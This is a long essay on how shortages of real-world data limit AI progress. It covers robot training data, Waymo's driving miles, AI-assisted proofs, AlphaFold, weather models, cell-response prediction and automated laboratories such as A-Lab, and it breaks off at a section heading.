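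In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (August 2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, a ratio of 100,000 to one. A rough calculation gives a similar reading time. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take about 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleeping.

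Goldberg adds that at the current rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. But that rate is one robot-year of data per year, and 10,000 robots working around the clock would need ten years, plus the time to build them. The estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and nobody knows whether it does. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, and uses the gap to argue about how to collect data until then.

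### Five sources of robot data

The most direct source of robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records its cameras and joints. The recordings match what the robot can physically do, but operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings prove useful. Each hour of recording also occupies a robot and a person. Potter describes "data collection factories" where people's only job is to steer robots. The Shanghai company AgiBot has run one with about 100 robots.

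Unusable recordings raise the cost of teleoperation, as a calculation with invented prices shows. If an operator earns $20 an hour, a $40,000 robot lasts 8,000 hours and a quarter of the recordings are usable, each usable hour costs $100. Recording a person with a head-mounted camera costs little more than the wage. The parts for one open camera design cost less than $200, according to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. At these prices, 100,000 years of recordings would cost about $88 billion by teleoperation and $18 billion by camera. Leading AI companies already spend tens of billions a year on computing, so price alone would not rule out either method.

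Simulation is far cheaper per hour and works well for robots that walk or fly, but it is much less reliable for robots that handle objects. When a gripper closes on a glass, the result depends on exactly where the surfaces touch, how they deform, and how microscopic roughness changes the friction between them. Goldberg explains that these factors are very hard to measure and model, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass. A robot can therefore learn a movement that works only in the simulator.

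According to topicqueue, a test called GAUGE measured this gap between simulation and reality by comparing three physics simulators with the recorded motion of real objects in 14 kinds of task. None was accurate in every kind of task, and the largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects. But Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports for NVIDIA that researchers now use simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. All of these depend on contact, so the gap may be narrowing for some of the work that Goldberg considered unreliable.

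Workers can also perform a task while holding a robot's gripper. The electronics company Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours of such recordings, from more than 1,700 settings, to train its model Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The gripper in the recordings is like the one on the robot, so the recorded movements need less adjustment to suit the robot. But the recordings leave out the robot's arm, which has limited reach and its own motors, so Xiaomi added a second training stage that included more than 7,200 hours of data from real robots in homes.

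Video of people using their bare hands is easier still to collect. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's figure, but it is extremely difficult to recover precise three-dimensional movements from flat images. Newer collections also track the hands and head of the person wearing the camera. But O'Shei (2026) notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that they lack data on the forces in a robot's joints, the sense of touch and the limits of its motors. Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Motus2* that camera images often don't show whether a fingertip is slipping or has let go, partly because the hand hides the object. They give their robot stereo vision and touch sensors to compensate.

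Robots may need touch sensing less than experts expected. The designer of a list of hard challenges for humanoid robots thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. The company Physical Intelligence did both without force sensors by collecting more demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer admits he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

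Finally, robots can collect data while they earn money. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines gathered 22 years of recordings in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages for paying customers. That was 22 times the largest teleoperated dataset, but it covers only package handling. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots reliable at one job, then using their data to move into neighbouring jobs, as Ambi did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them. This approach yields a lot of data early on, but the data becomes more varied only as fast as the company can find new jobs that its robots do well enough to sell.

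### From 10,000 hours to a million

In November 2025 Build AI released 10,000 hours of first-person video from 2,153 factory workers. It later released more than 100,000 hours from 14,228 workers, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*. *DreamDojo* (2026), a research model from February, was trained on 44,000 hours. In August Dyna Robotics (2026), whose robots work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, announced Dyna-2, a model trained on more than a million hours. In November NVIDIA released 100,000 hours from Human-1M, its own million-hour collection, and kept the rest private.

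Collecting data has also become a business. *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) describes another public release of 100,000 hours, covering cleaning, construction and shop work. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, pays gig workers to film themselves and says its customers include three leading AI companies.

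A million hours is about 114 years of continuous video, or 170 years by Dyna Robotics' count, which includes only waking hours. If human video counts fully as robot data, Goldberg's ratio has fallen from 100,000 to below 1,000 in a year. Recordings from real robots have grown much less. *HumanScale* (2026) describes one of the larger examples, the 20,000 hours used to train a model called LingBot-VA.

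| Collection | Recorded from | Hours | Years | Goldberg's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in Goldberg's 2025 estimate | Robots | About 9,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| LingBot-VA | Robots | 20,000 | 2.3 | 44,000 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, first stage | Hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| Dyna-2 | People's hands | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 |

### Does video of people count as robot data?

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots perform better when their models are trained on more video of people at work. They trained a model to predict wrist and finger movements in up to 20,854 hours of video, then gave it robot demonstrations of five delicate tasks, usually 100 for each. The tasks included separating one card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe. On a scale where 1 means completing the task, the robot's average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours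 of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, and the gains had not levelled off.

Their method still needs robot data. The team also tried teaching the robot new tasks from a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones. This worked only if the model had first trained on the large video collection and then on a small set of matched recordings, about 50 hours from people and four from robots. With that training, the robot folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed bottle caps in 55%. The tests were small, and most policies got ten attempts per task.

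*HumanScale* trained models on equal hours of either human video or robot recordings, then trained them all on the same robot demonstrations. The models that started with human video predicted real robot movements more accurately, especially on tasks missing from the demonstrations. This suggests that an hour of human video can be at least as useful as an hour of robot recordings in the first stage of training. A likely reason is that people with cameras work in many more places than robots do, so their recordings are more varied.

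*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study, run in November. It trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video, then gave each model 50 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Each model was tested 2,500 times in each of several conditions. In the same setting as the demonstrations, the success rate rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of video to 80.0% with 10,000. With unfamiliar backgrounds and table surfaces, it rose from 25.2% to 58.1%.

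A second design, which predicts upcoming video before choosing its movements, succeeded about 88% of the time in the familiar setting, with either 50,000 hours of human video or none. The video mainly helped in unfamiliar scenes, where success rose from 49.1% with 100 hours to 73.2% with 50,000.

The kind of video mattered too. With 1,000 hours of video that lacked information on hand movements, the success rate in unfamiliar scenes was 13.0%. Adding that information for half the footage raised the rate to 34.8%. Ordinary web video lacks this information, so it is a poor substitute unless software can recover the movements. Extra hours of video also brought larger gains when they covered new tasks and places.

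Human video can replace some robot demonstrations, but it takes a lot of video. In unfamiliar scenes, a model trained on 5,000 hours of video and five demonstrations per task beat a model trained on no video and 50 demonstrations per task. Across the 50 tasks, the video saved 2,250 short demonstrations, or about one for every 2.2 hours of video. However, a company has to collect the video only once and can reuse it for many more tasks.

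Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data. In tests on physical robots, average success on 20 tasks, without training on those tasks, rose from 20.0% to 30.5%. The gain came from data collected without robots, but the robots still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

Dyna-2 used far more video. On 14 tasks, after some training on robot data, its average score was 20% with 1,000 hours of human video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. These averages hide a sudden jump on one task. The robot never managed to turn a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. Dyna Robotics designed and scored these tests itself and has released neither the model nor the data, so outsiders cannot yet confirm the trend, as topicqueue points out.

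*What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against counting human video in full. The team trained world models, which take a starting image and a series of hand movements and predict what the camera will see next. They scored how well the predicted outlines of hands and objects overlapped with the real ones. A perfect prediction would score about 0.9, because the software that traces the outlines makes mistakes.

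The models became good at predicting hands, with scores approaching a limit of about 0.8. They were much worse at predicting objects. Increasing the video a hundredfold, from 300 to 30,000 hours, raised the object score by only 0.09, to 0.527, and the fitted curve levels off at 0.565. In one example, the model placed the hands almost exactly right but gave the paper they were folding the wrong shape. Hands hide the point of contact, and video doesn't record forces. Making the model four times as large raised the object limit by 0.034, so matching the limit for hands this way would take a model thousands of times larger. A training method that concentrated on moving objects raised the object score slightly, to 0.546.

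These results are consistent with the improvements in robots, because a robot can look at the paper after each fold and correct its next movement, so it does not have to predict every crease. But a simulated world learned from human video cannot yet replace real practice, because the simulated objects often respond wrongly. Dong and colleagues find that training methods matter, and a software intelligence explosion would give such a model more algorithms and thinking time, but it would not by itself supply measurements of force.

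### What the next improvement costs

Ma and colleagues' results roughly follow a logarithmic law:

Success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours of video)

Each tenfold increase in video adds the same number of percentage points, b, which was 4.43 for the first design in the familiar setting. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours takes 9,000 more hours. Getting the same gain again takes another 90,000 hours, and the next takes 900,000. If each hour costs the same, each gain costs ten times as much as the one before.

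The table extends the second design's results along a line between its scores at 100 and 50,000 hours. The assumed price is $20 an hour.

| Test condition | Success with 50,000 hours | Gain per tenfold increase | Video needed for 90% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds and table surfaces | 73.2% | 8.9 points | 3.8 million hours | $76 million |
| Also clutter, changed lighting and changed table height | 42.9% | 7.9 points | 43 billion hours | $870 billion |

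No company would pay the second price, and a trend measured up to 50,000 hours can't be reliably extended to 43 billion. But the difference between the rows shows how much the cost depends on the variety a robot has to handle, and why companies try to improve their methods as well as buy more video. Ma and colleagues' finished model succeeded 68.9% of the time in the harder condition after the same 50,000 hours. A version that also learned from robot data and received a picture of the desired result reached 84.6%.

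AI researchers could help most here by looking for designs that raise the whole line. Raising b would be especially valuable. If each tenfold increase added 16 points instead of 7.9, the second row would need about 44 million hours, a thousandth as many, and would cost under $1 billion. The recordings would still have to include enough different kitchens, workshops and farms.

### What robots do reliably

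Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks in February 2026, looking for evidence of reliable performance, not just impressive demonstrations. The table gives examples.

| State of the technology | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting pipes under water |
| Pilot services | Delivering food, carrying people through large buildings |
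| Working in the laboratory | Folding simple laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting packages |
| Severe limits | Connecting cables inside a computer, cleaning a kitchen, inserting keys |
| Only fragments shown | Cooking simple meals, assembling flat-pack furniture |

Robots are better at moving around than at handling objects. A 10-centimetre error can be harmless when a robot is crossing a room, but not when it is reaching for a glass. Warehouses are also easier for robots than homes, because a company can arrange a warehouse around its machines. Stanford's latest AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Ticong (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

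Robots can become highly reliable at a narrow job through practice. Dyna Robotics' earlier model folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. Working reliably in a new place is harder. The company reports that at a customer's site where the earlier model had not trained, 46% of its work passed the quality check. The newer model, Dyna-2, had not trained there either, and 87% of its work passed.

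Teaching a robot a new task now takes less robot data than it used to. Xiaomi taught its model four complicated tasks, including packing phones and refilling printers, with an average of under 10 hours of robot demonstrations each. The model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for a leading earlier model given the same demonstrations. With up to 40 hours per task, its success rate rose to 85%. These figures support Davidson's view that broad training can reduce the data needed to learn the next skill. But an 85% success rate is still too low for most factories, and the last few points of reliability may take much more practice than the first 75.

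General-purpose AI models cannot yet make up for the shortage of data by reasoning. Anthropic found that they handled objects far better when they could use a separate program trained on robot movements than when they controlled the robot directly. Newer models are better at noticing when that program is about to make a mistake. A model and the program together still usually do worse than the program alone, although the strongest models help with tasks the program cannot do by itself.

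### How Waymo built up its miles

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and later made it a separate company, Waymo. For years a trained driver sat behind the wheel of each test car, ready to take over. Google reported 140,000 miles of such driving in October 2010, and Waymo reported 10 million in October 2018 and 20 million in January 2020. In October 2020, 11 years after the project began, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area.

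Growth since then has been much faster. Waymo announced its first million miles with nobody behind the wheel in early 2023 and 100 million in July 2025. The total had passed 300 million by October 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). It was growing by 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At an average of 20 miles an hour, 300 million miles is 15 million hours of driving, which is 15 times as long as the video behind Dyna-2 and covers only one occupation.

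Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo's service covered 13 American metropolitan areas by September 2026. Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* put more than 3,600 cars in ten of those areas. Waymo can now expand quickly. In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five places within a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars gave more than 1.5 million rides in California in September, but drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

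### Why safety limited each round of learning

A package-sorting robot can earn money while dropping a few packages an hour, but a self-driving car cannot carry the public if it makes serious mistakes that often. A developer therefore has to test the car on easy roads and show that it is safe there before moving to harder ones, where it meets the situations it still needs to learn about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write for AI as Normal Technology, use self-driving cars as an example of this gradual feedback loop. They argue that better performance permits wider use, which supplies the data for further improvement, and that safety limits how fast the loop can run.

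Evidence of safety takes a long time to collect because serious crashes are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate than that, a self-driving car company would need them to drive about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo would take 15 months to cover that distance at its present pace, but it would have taken 25 years at the 10 million miles a year it was driving around 2019. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can show a lower injury rate far sooner.

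New roads can also expose gaps in a very large dataset. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they had driven into construction zones, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city. Waymo had more than 300 million miles of experience by then, but its cars were still not reliable enough in construction zones, and the ban stopped the real freeway driving that would have helped them improve.

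### Would a better learner have needed fewer miles?

The history of self-driving cars partly reflects the learning methods of its time. Waymo's engineers started before modern neural networks were proven, and they spent years improving sensors and maps as well as software. Waymo's cars drove millions of miles before 2020, but teenagers learn with far less practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently require that much. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, or that AI researchers had improved in the meantime, might have been ready after a small fraction of those miles.

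Waymo also did not need most of the 300 million miles to start its service. It opened to the public after a little over 20 million, and about two-thirds of the driverless total has come since July 2025, mainly as a result of the service's success. More miles alone were not enough for its competitors. Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles while supervising its driver-assistance software before the company offered its first robotaxi rides in 2025.

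Better learning would let a car drive well sooner, but it would not automatically shorten the time needed to prove that the car is safe. The 250 million miles calculated above depend on how rarely people die in crashes, not on how the car was trained. A company could reduce the number of miles needed by showing that simulated crashes or near misses predict real ones, but regulators would have to accept that evidence. It could also complete the miles sooner by putting more cars on the road at once, but that would expose more people to cars whose safety was still uncertain.

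Household and factory robots don't have to take as long as Waymo did. A robot that folds towels badly does little harm, so its owner can let it practise on real work much earlier. The delay should be longer where a mistake can hurt someone, as when a robot lifts a patient or handles boiling water. Driving was also easier to simulate. A car's main job is to avoid touching things, which simulators reproduce fairly well, while a kitchen robot has to touch almost everything it works with.

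## Which sciences can AI advance without new measurements?

Sciences differ in how much measurement it takes to check an answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof without any measurements, but a prediction about a living cell remains a guess until somebody grows the cells and measures them. Showing that a self-driving car is safe takes hundreds of millions of miles, however well the car drives. Some fields, such as weather forecasting, had collected decades of measurements before AI could learn from them.

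### Proofs that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with Claude, and the timeline of their work begins on October 6. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified it as correct in about a day.

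Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only as a polynomial in the size of the grid (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The new proofs show that there is no polynomial bound on the number needed for the permanent.

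Many results take far less time than the Riemann proof did. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. That success rate is acceptable when attempts cost little and a program can pick out the successes, but only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. People have to check the rest by reading them, and OpenAI withdrew three within days.

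None of this work required new data from the world. A proof is correct if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and a computer can check this without measuring anything. The models did need existing mathematics to learn from, but most of it was already digital. They can also train on their own successful proofs. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so this data stays correct even if only one attempt in a million succeeds.

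Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs, and Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026. Breitner responded by writing a checker that has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Volunteers ran this checker and several others on the Riemann proof. They also confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the Riemann Hypothesis itself and not a similar statement.

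AI has also made proofs faster to check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a proof that Harald Helfgott first announced in 2013. It eventually grew to more than 500 pages and was formally verified only in November 2026. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be slow work for experts, and Meta's attempt to automate it, published in May 2026, was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

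Mathematics, where results are easy to check, has advanced faster than forecasters expected. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. But Williams suggests that AI's ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

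Mathematics can prove that a physical theory is well defined, but it takes experiments to establish that nature follows it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, for example, announces a result on the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

### AlphaFold and fifty years of protein structures

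A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment was slow for most of the last century. In the 1950s, researchers purified proteins from sources such as sperm whale muscle, grew crystals, and recorded on photographic film how the crystals scattered X-rays. They then built a wire model of the protein by hand.

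Biologists founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971, with seven structures. The review *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* describes it as the first open-access archive of its kind. Each entry gives the positions of a molecule's atoms in a shared format, so one program can read structures from any laboratory. Journals came to require authors to deposit their structures, so the archive grew as a by-product of ordinary research.

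The archive now holds more than 200,000 experimental structures. *Impact*, from the archive's American operator, RCSB PDB, estimates that replacing them would cost over $20 billion, at an average of $100,000 each. An RCSB PDB leaflet puts the cost at $23 billion and the archive's growth at nearly 10% a year. At that rate, about 20,000 structures a year, laboratories would need about a decade to rebuild the collection. Leading AI companies could afford the $20 billion, but in 2020 they could not have used money to replace the decades of work that went into the archive.

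Biologists also had a trustworthy test. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. Teams predict the structures from the amino-acid sequences alone, and they can't tune their programs to the answers because the answers are unpublished. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place.

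Google DeepMind's AlphaFold starts with a protein's sequence and searches databases for related sequences from other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with a table of how each pair of amino acids may be related, then calculates positions for the atoms. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is (BioRN). DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank. It then had the network predict about 350,000 more, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on both the real and predicted structures.

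The 2018 version of AlphaFold won the CASP protein structure prediction contest with a median score of just under 60 on the hardest proteins. In 2020, a redesigned version scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 across all proteins. The public archive of protein structures had grown by only about a fifth, so most of the improvement came from the algorithm. OpenFold's developers later found that their open reconstruction of AlphaFold worked surprisingly well even with a much smaller and less varied training set. A better algorithm might therefore have succeeded years earlier with a smaller archive, but it would still have needed an archive. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, called public data "essential" to AlphaFold's development.

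DeepMind and its partners have since published predicted structures for over 200 million proteins. Determining that many structures by experiment, at $100,000 each, would cost $20 trillion. The predictions cannot replace every experiment, but they let a biologist start with a plausible structure.

AlphaFold is weaker where the archive has few examples. Its third version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs, but according to a news report reposted by Human Progress, too few public structures show such binding for the uses that drug companies care about most. The companies hold thousands of suitable structures privately, and a group of them planned to train their own model on these. The missing measurements had already been made but were not public, like the business records that AI companies cannot download.

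### Learning the weather from old forecasts

Weather forecasters had even more convenient data. In a reanalysis, a weather service reruns a modern forecasting model over past decades and corrects it with observations from the time. The result is a complete record of the atmosphere on a regular grid, including places without a weather station. Google DeepMind trained its model GraphCast on 39 years of ERA5, the reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In 2023, DeepMind reported that GraphCast was more accurate than the centre's leading conventional model on about 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

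Checking a weather forecast takes almost no extra work, because stations and satellites already record the weather that follows. Each new forecast still needs fresh measurements, since it has to start from the current state of the atmosphere.

A long record can also lack the events that matter most. Researchers led by Y. Qiang Sun and Pedram Hassanzadeh at the University of Chicago removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from a weather model's training data, and the model then underestimated category 5 storms. It did better when the data included strong storms from a different ocean, which suggests that a gap in one region's record is less serious if the data include similar events from elsewhere.

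### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists want a program that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or to a change in one of its genes. They usually record the response as gene expression, meaning how active each of thousands of genes is. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. Five were foundation models, which had first trained on large collections of data from single cells.

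One test used an experiment on leukaemia cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. A simple rule predicts the effect of changing a pair by adding the effects of the two separate changes. For example, if a gene's activity is normally 10 and rises to 12 after the first change alone and 13 after the second alone, the rule predicts 15 after both. *Simple Perform better*, a set of notes on the study, reports that every deep-learning model had a substantially higher error than this rule.

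Addition works well because most effects add up. Among about 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, the researchers detected 5,035 interactions, or 4%, in which the joint effect differed from the sum. But biologists need a model mainly for that 4%, since they can predict the rest by addition. Slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025) show that all the models were worse at finding these interactions than a rule that always predicts no change. A linear model did at least as well as the deep-learning models at predicting the effects of changes to genes that were missing from the training data.

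An October 2025 reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attributes the models' poor results to the scoring. Most genes hardly react to any one change, so a score that averages over all genes can make an uninformative prediction look good. The reply tested 13 scores on 14 datasets to see which clearly separated a very good prediction from an uninformative one. On the scores that did, the deep-learning models beat most of the simple rules, and sometimes even addition.

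The models have therefore probably learned something, but their advantage is so small that it depends on which score is used. By contrast, AlphaFold's improvement in 2020 was obvious on the score its field had used for years.

More data could help, but the range of possible experiments is enormous. About 20,000 human genes make 200 million possible pairs, and the experiment on leukaemia cells covered 124 of them. A protein's structure is also fairly stable, while a cell's response depends on the type of cell, the dose and the time of measurement. *TxPert*, a paper from the company laboratory Valence Labs, notes that developers usually train and test their models on one dataset at a time, which limits how well the models work on other kinds of cell. Valence's model is designed to compensate by using known biochemical relationships between genes.

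Biologists have started to build larger collections. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, contains measurements of 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines under about 1,100 drug treatments. It has roughly 1,800 cells for each combination of cell line and treatment, which is plenty, but all the cells are cancerous, so researchers can learn little from them about healthy tissue. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, created a dataset for a contest modelled on CASP. The institute silenced 300 genes one at a time in human stem cells and hid the results for 100 of them from the contestants.

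### Amodei's list of limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic names five factors that would limit progress if intelligence were abundant. The examples in the table come mostly from the fields above.

| Limit | Example | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days to grow and respond | Choose experiments that reveal more |
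| Need for data | Few public structures show drugs bound to proteins | Learn more from each structure |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until a forecast is useless | Extend the forecast slightly |
| Human constraints | Companies keep structures private, and new drugs must pass clinical trials | Find terms on which owners will share |
| Physical laws | The wavelength of light limits an ordinary microscope | Invent a different kind of microscope |

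The first two limits barely affect mathematics, which helps explain why it advanced so fast in 2026. AI could make progress on protein structure and weather without new measurements only because people had already collected the necessary data. Cell biology faces both limits. Amodei's example of a data shortage is particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A smarter theorist might not do much better, except by helping to get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

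Amodei thinks these limits can change. Over time, AI might design a laboratory test that replaces animal experiments, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. In a passage quoted by the review site Brothers Judd, Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Amodei thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could increase the rate tenfold or more.

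The history of microscopes supports part of this argument, because a clever idea made a physical limit matter less. Ordinary light microscopes blur details smaller than about 200 nanometres. Physicists got round this by making fluorescent molecules light up a few at a time, so that a computer could locate each one separately.

How much AI could speed up such inventions depends on what caused the earlier delays. Amodei notes that about 25 years passed between the discovery of CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, and its use for editing genes. Much of that delay was probably because researchers missed an idea that many AIs doing research might have found quickly. Cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins, also took decades to show individual atoms, but that required better electron detectors as well as better software.

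A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could be confident these bottlenecks have no workaround, since AI could devote far more thought to them than people ever have. That is a good reason not to call any of them permanent, but a workaround still takes time to build and use, and a new instrument starts with no archive of past measurements. If a new instrument cut the cost of a measurement from $100,000 to $1,000, a collection of 200,000 measurements, as large as the Protein Data Bank, would cost $200 million instead of $20 billion. Many companies could afford that, but if each measurement took 20 days, a laboratory that ran 100 at a time would need about 110 years to complete the collection.

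## How far can automated laboratories speed up experiments?

An automated laboratory runs experiments in a repeating cycle with little human handling. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it, software chooses an experiment based on its current estimates, robots prepare and measure the samples, and the results update those estimates before the software chooses again.

Each experimental cycle includes time spent deciding what to try, handling the samples, and waiting for the reaction, growth or disease to run its course. AI can cut the time spent deciding from days to minutes. Robots can weigh, mix and measure faster than people and can work all night, but neither AI nor robots change how quickly a crystal forms or a tumour grows.

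Mistakes in physical handling are also more serious than mistakes in writing, because a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce materials or hurt someone. R&D World describes AutoLabs, a system in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into instructions for a laboratory robot. The robot fully carried out two of five test experiments.

### A-Lab and its disputed discoveries

A-Lab, run by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robots mixed the ingredients, baked them, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays. Crystals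 scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged, so a program could compare the product's pattern with the one expected from the target. If the target made up half of the product or less, the software tried a new recipe.

In 17 days, A-Lab tried 355 recipes and reportedly made 41 of the 58 targets. It also recorded which pairs of ingredients had reacted and what they had formed, and skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer. This cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80% for some targets.

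At A-Lab, mixing took nine minutes and an X-ray scan took eight. Heating took far longer because the furnaces needed over two hours to reach 300°C, stayed at full temperature for four hours and then cooled slowly. A-Lab partly made up for this by heating up to 32 samples at once across four furnaces.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the 41 products and two more made with human help, and concluded that none was a new material. They argued that the software had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements randomly share the same positions in the crystal. The predictions had given each element its own positions, which counts as a different material but can produce a nearly identical X-ray pattern.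 Software that checks only whether the expected compound fits the pattern can therefore miss a known compound that fits just as well.

According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 that a person could analyse the samples better, but that the team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, reanalysed the other 40 by hand, and confirmed 36; the results for the other four were inconclusive. On this account, the robots usually made the intended compounds, but the claim to have discovered dozens of new materials no longer held.

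Such errors can also spoil the next experiment. If a laboratory misidentifies its products, the software chooses its next recipes from false results.

Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that by June 2026 A-Lab was working at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras from home and tries to fix the problem.

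### Testing 36,000 mixtures for making protein

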